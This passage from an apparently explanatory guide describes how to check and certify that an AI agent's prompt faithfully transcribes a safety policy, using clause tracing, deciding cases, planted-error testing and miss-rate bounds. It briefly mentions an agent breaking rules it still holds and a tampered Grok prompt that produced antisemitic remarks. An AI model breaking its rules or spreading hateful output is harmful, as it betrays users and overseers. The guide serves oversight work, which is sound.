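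Some text doesn't split into clauses. Anthropic says in its announcement of the constitution that it doesn't intend the document to be a rigid legal one, and much of the constitution gives reasons and requires judgment. The procedure suits the constitution's "hard constraints", the few things Claude should never do, much better than its advice about weighing competing values. The certificate should list the passages it doesn't cover.

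### Steps 3 and 4: match the clauses, then compare their words

In the third step, the checker traces clauses in both directions, as with formal rules. Safety engineers call this requirements tracing when they link requirements to the parts of a design. The checker keeps one table that starts from the source clauses, where blanks mark omissions, and another that starts from the transcribed rules, where blanks mark additions.

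Two clauses in the invented policy have no counterpart in the prompt. The prompt also contains a rule, "Ask before doing anything risky", that has no basis in the policy. The team restores the two clauses and deletes that rule.

This step requires choosing how loose a match to accept. A match shows only that two clauses are about the same thing. If nine source clauses all match a rule such as "Follow the change procedure", the table has no blanks, but the agent has lost the details of all nine. A rule matched to many source clauses is therefore a warning sign.

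The next step is a word comparison, used only to flag possible changes in meaning. For each matched pair, a program lists the differences in "not", "unless", "only", "all", "may", "must", "before" and similar words. It also lists every number with its unit, because a transcription could change "30 minutes" to "30 hours".

A matching word list must never be enough to clear a clause, because swapping "agent" and "user" can change the meaning without changing the list. When most clauses are near-copies, alarms are rare and a person can check them all. In a plain-language rewrite, nearly every clause will raise an alarm, because even a good rewrite of the running rule, such as "delete a file only if the user has approved", uses different logic words. The list is then more useful for highlighting words for whoever reads the clause.

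### Steps 5 and 6: choose the right check and write deciding cases

The form of the transcription determines the main check.

| Form | Main check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | character-by-character comparison | any difference |
| Restated English | two-way entailment on whole clauses, plus a judge from a different model family than the writer | entailment fails in either direction, or the judge names a case |
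| Summary | support for each claim, then a separate search for omissions | an unsupported claim or a missing clause |
| Formal rule with a trusted reference | solver | a counterexample |
| Formal rule without a reference | back-translation by a model that can't see the source, plus repeated formalisation | a missing condition, or formulas that disagree |
| Grading rubric or moderation prompt | labelled examples | a verdict that differs from the label |

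The sixth step applies to all of these forms except exact copies. A deciding case is a specific situation in which one fact settles what the rule requires. The checker starts with a situation that the rule allows, then changes one fact at a time so that there is a case on each side of every condition and exception. Take clause 57 of the invented policy:

> The agent must not restart a production server unless the on-call engineer has approved the restart within the last 30 minutes. This clause does not apply during a declared outage.

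The model rewrote the rule as "Restart a production server only with an engineer's approval from the last 30 minutes." In the starting case, the on-call engineer approved the restart of a production server 20 minutes ago and there is no outage.

| Case | Source | Transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | allowed | allowed |
| Nobody has approved | forbidden | forbidden |
| The approval came 40 minutes ago | forbidden | forbidden |
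| An engineer who isn't on call approved | forbidden | allowed |
| Nobody has approved, but it is a test server | allowed | allowed |
| Nobody has approved, but there is a declared outage | allowed | forbidden |

The table shows that the rewrite is weaker in one case and stronger in another, and reading it requires no knowledge of entailment models. It has six cases, whereas trying every combination of five facts would take up to 32. Aviation engineers limit the number of cases in the same way when they test flight software, where they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

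The checker should also write cases for every condition in the transcription. If the model had added "on weekdays", no case based on the source would mention the day of the week. Thresholds need a case exactly at the limit, since "within 30 minutes" and "less than 30 minutes ago" differ only there.

Whoever decides the source verdicts shouldn't see the transcription first, because it suggests an interpretation. For a similar reason, whoever decides the transcription verdicts should work from the transcription alone. At an average of four cases per clause, the invented policy needs 800 source verdicts. A language model can draft the cases, but a person should confirm the source verdicts. The team can reuse those verdicts for every later transcription.

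OpenAI's labelled responses are deciding cases for rubrics. The *SIGMA* tasks are an even closer match, because they form 7,137 pairs that differ in one key fact, such as whether someone authorized an action. But in *SIGMA* the model also decided the right behavior in each case, so a misreading of the specification could affect both the cases and the rubrics.

### Step 7: plant errors to measure the checks

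Programmers use mutation testing to check their tests. They put a small bug into a copy of a program and see whether any test fails. The same method works for checks on rules. The team takes 60 clauses whose transcriptions a person has already confirmed, reverses the meaning of each with one edit, and mixes them with unaltered clauses. It then runs all the automatic checks as usual and counts how many of the 60 they flag.

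Each planted error needs a deciding case to prove that the edit changes a verdict. Otherwise the test may count a harmless edit as a miss. Habib and colleagues' check missed 11 overbroad permissions, but several of these don't seem to have been errors. In one, the edit replaced "notification" with "acceptance", but the source sentence was about "notifications of acceptance and rejection", so it supported the altered rule too.

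Suppose the checks flag all 60. This doesn't mean that they never miss anything. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^60 = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation, here 3/60, or 5%. If the transcription contains four real errors, the checks will miss, on average, at most 4 × 0.049, or about 0.2, of them. Repeating the calculation with other results shows how much this limit depends on the size of the test.

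| Planted errors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Expected misses among 4 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | at most 1.0 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | at most 0.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | at most 0.2 |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | at most 0.04 |

At the limit where an average of 0.2 errors get through, there is still an 18% chance that at least one of the four does. The first row shows why the number of planted errors of each kind matters. If the 60 edits include only ten dropped exceptions, catching all ten is compatible with missing a quarter of dropped exceptions in general. A team that worries most about exceptions should plant more of them.

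The number of real errors isn't known in advance, but the review in step 8 gives an estimate. If reviewers confirm four errors among the flagged clauses and the checks miss 4.9% of real errors, the expected number still hidden is 4 × 0.049/0.951, again about 0.2. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few errors.

The team uses the unaltered clauses to measure the false alarm rate. If the checks flag 8% of these clauses, they will also flag about 16 of the 196 correct clauses in the policy. Including the four errors, a person has about 20 clauses to read instead of 200. A team can nearly always lower its miss rate by accepting more false alarms, and for a safety specification that is usually a good trade.

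### Why planted errors may be easier to find

The results of Habib and colleagues suggest that real errors are harder to find than planted ones, but all of these limits assume that they are equally easy to find. Their language-model check found 94.6% of 650 planted errors by itself, but only 84% of the translator's 31 real errors even with the help of the five simple tests. The miss rate was about three times as high for real errors (16% against 5.4%). At that ratio, the expected number of misses in the invented policy would rise from 0.2 to about 0.6, though 31 errors are too few to rely on the exact ratio.

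Wording is one likely reason that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. When Habib and colleagues planted a wrong actor, resource or action, the new name shared no words with the old one and didn't appear in the source sentence. All five of the missed real errors stayed close to the source's wording. Another likely reason is that a person plants errors in all sorts of clauses, while a model makes most of its errors in clauses that are hard to read, where a judge is also likely to make mistakes.

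The best remedy is to save every real error that a reviewer confirms and include it in the next test, ideally in the model's exact words. A team that is just starting can have a weaker model transcribe the same policy and collect its mistakes, which will be more natural than template edits, though perhaps cruder than a strong model's mistakes. It also helps to put more of the planted errors into long clauses with exceptions and cross-references.

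### Steps 8 and 9: settle the flags and recheck every rewrite

A reviewer needs the complete source clause, the definitions it relies on, the transcription, and the case that caused the flag. If the transcription is wrong, someone corrects it. If it is right, the reviewer records why. If the source can be read two ways, the question goes to whoever owns the policy, because choosing between the readings is a policy decision.

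Of the 75 sentences that Habib and colleagues' check flagged, 26 had errors, 24 had minor problems such as a name that was slightly too general, and 25 were correct. Reviewers who see that many false alarms can start to dismiss flags out of habit. A short reason with each flag helps them judge faster. The judge's one-line explanation named both the wrong resource and the right one for 81% of the overbroad permissions the check caught. Planting a few errors in the reviewers' queue shows whether they are still reading carefully.

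Reviewers should decide how the rule applies to a specific case instead of scoring similarity. In the law students' ratings that Baral reanalysed, two students gave a clause the same score only 26% of the time. Reviewers can more easily agree on a question such as "Does this rule forbid the restart?" If two reviewers disagree even about that, the source is probably ambiguous.

The ninth step is to repeat the checks after every rewrite, including the corrections from step 8. The team should compare each new version with the source, not just with the previous transcription, because small changes can add up. If the source changes, the team needs to recheck the changed clauses and every clause that refers to them. If the team replaces the judge model or edits its prompt, the old miss rate no longer applies, and the team needs to run the planted errors again to measure a new one.

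Even a layout change warrants rerunning the deciding cases if a language model will read the rules. According to *Policy-as-Prompt*, replacing paragraphs with bullet points or altering the punctuation can significantly change a model's decisions. A person comparing the two versions would find no difference in meaning.

Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, recalls that in July 2025 an unauthorized change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Comparing the hash of the running prompt with the hash in the certificate would reveal such a change immediately. Outsiders can't normally see the running prompt, so Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer's hardware signs a record of the prompt in use.

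### What a certificate can claim

A certificate should state what the team compared, what it did and what the results were, in terms that someone else could verify. For the invented policy it might read:

> This certificate covers the agent prompt, version 7, as a transcription of the Server Agent Policy, version 3.2. The hashes of both files are attached. Each of the 200 policy clauses has a matching rule in the prompt, and each rule has a source. The certificate does not cover the policy's introduction. Automatic checks flagged 20 clauses, and two reviewers read them against the policy, corrected four and accepted 16. The team then repeated the checks on the corrected prompt and found no further errors. Before this review, the same checks flagged all 60 planted errors, which puts the miss rate for errors of those kinds below 5% with 95% confidence. The miss rate for other errors is unknown.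 Clause 112 has two readings, and the prompt follows the one the policy owner chose, which is attached. This certificate does not cover whether the policy is safe or complete, or whether the agent obeys it. It expires if either file changes.

The sentence about clause 112 matters because a transcription can't be more definite than its source without adding something. Even documents revised many times are often ambiguous. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 user requests that set principles in model specifications against each other, and found thousands of cases in which the specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one interpretation. In the certificate, the team can list the ambiguities it noticed, but it can't guarantee that there are no others.

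Whether the agent follows its rules needs separate evidence, because the compaction tests showed that an agent can break a rule it still has or behave well after losing one. Chan argues that developers should report this evidence for each behavior in a specification, and points out that it is often unclear whether any evaluation covers a given behavior.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that their monitor enforces its formal policy, but they assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended. A transcription certificate is evidence for part of that assumption. The monitor's record of blocked actions isn't evidence for the certificate, because a monitor would enforce the wrong rule just as reliably.

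A certificate should also leave out overlap scores and any single accuracy percentage. With 0.2 expected misses in 200 clauses, a team could claim that 99.9% of the policy is right. That is a fair average, but it gives a clause about log formats the same weight as a clause about shutting down a hospital's servers. A more useful certificate lists the clauses where a mistake would have the worst consequences and states that a person read each of them.

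### Should automatic checks only rank clauses?

Baral argues that a metric that can't tell "must" from "may" should never decide whether a simplified clause is safe to publish. Such metrics should only rank clauses so that people know which to read first. The case is overwhelming for overlap scores and embedding similarity, since they can place a reversed clause above a faithful one. It is also strong for entailment models and judges, whose error rates vary so much between tasks that a published rate is a poor guide to how they will perform on the next specification.

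But ranking the clauses doesn't avoid the problem if nobody reads the whole list. If the team reads the 20 most suspicious clauses and then publishes all 200, the team has certified the other 180 by the automatic check alone, without calculating its miss rate. A team that can't read every clause is better off measuring that rate and reporting it.

A person should read every clause of a safety specification the first time someone transcribes it, using the checks to decide the reading order and to find errors they missed. This is often feasible. At three minutes per clause, 200 clauses take ten hours, which isn't much for rules that will govern an agent for months. Later versions can rely more on measured checks, because most clauses haven't changed and the deciding cases already exist.

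An exact copy of the complete clause can be accepted without a second reading, and so can a solver's proof that two formal rules are equivalent, provided that a person has reviewed the reference and the definitions. In both cases the program is more reliable than a tired reader. Any other clause that passes an automatic check can be read later, but a person should still read it if it could do serious harm.
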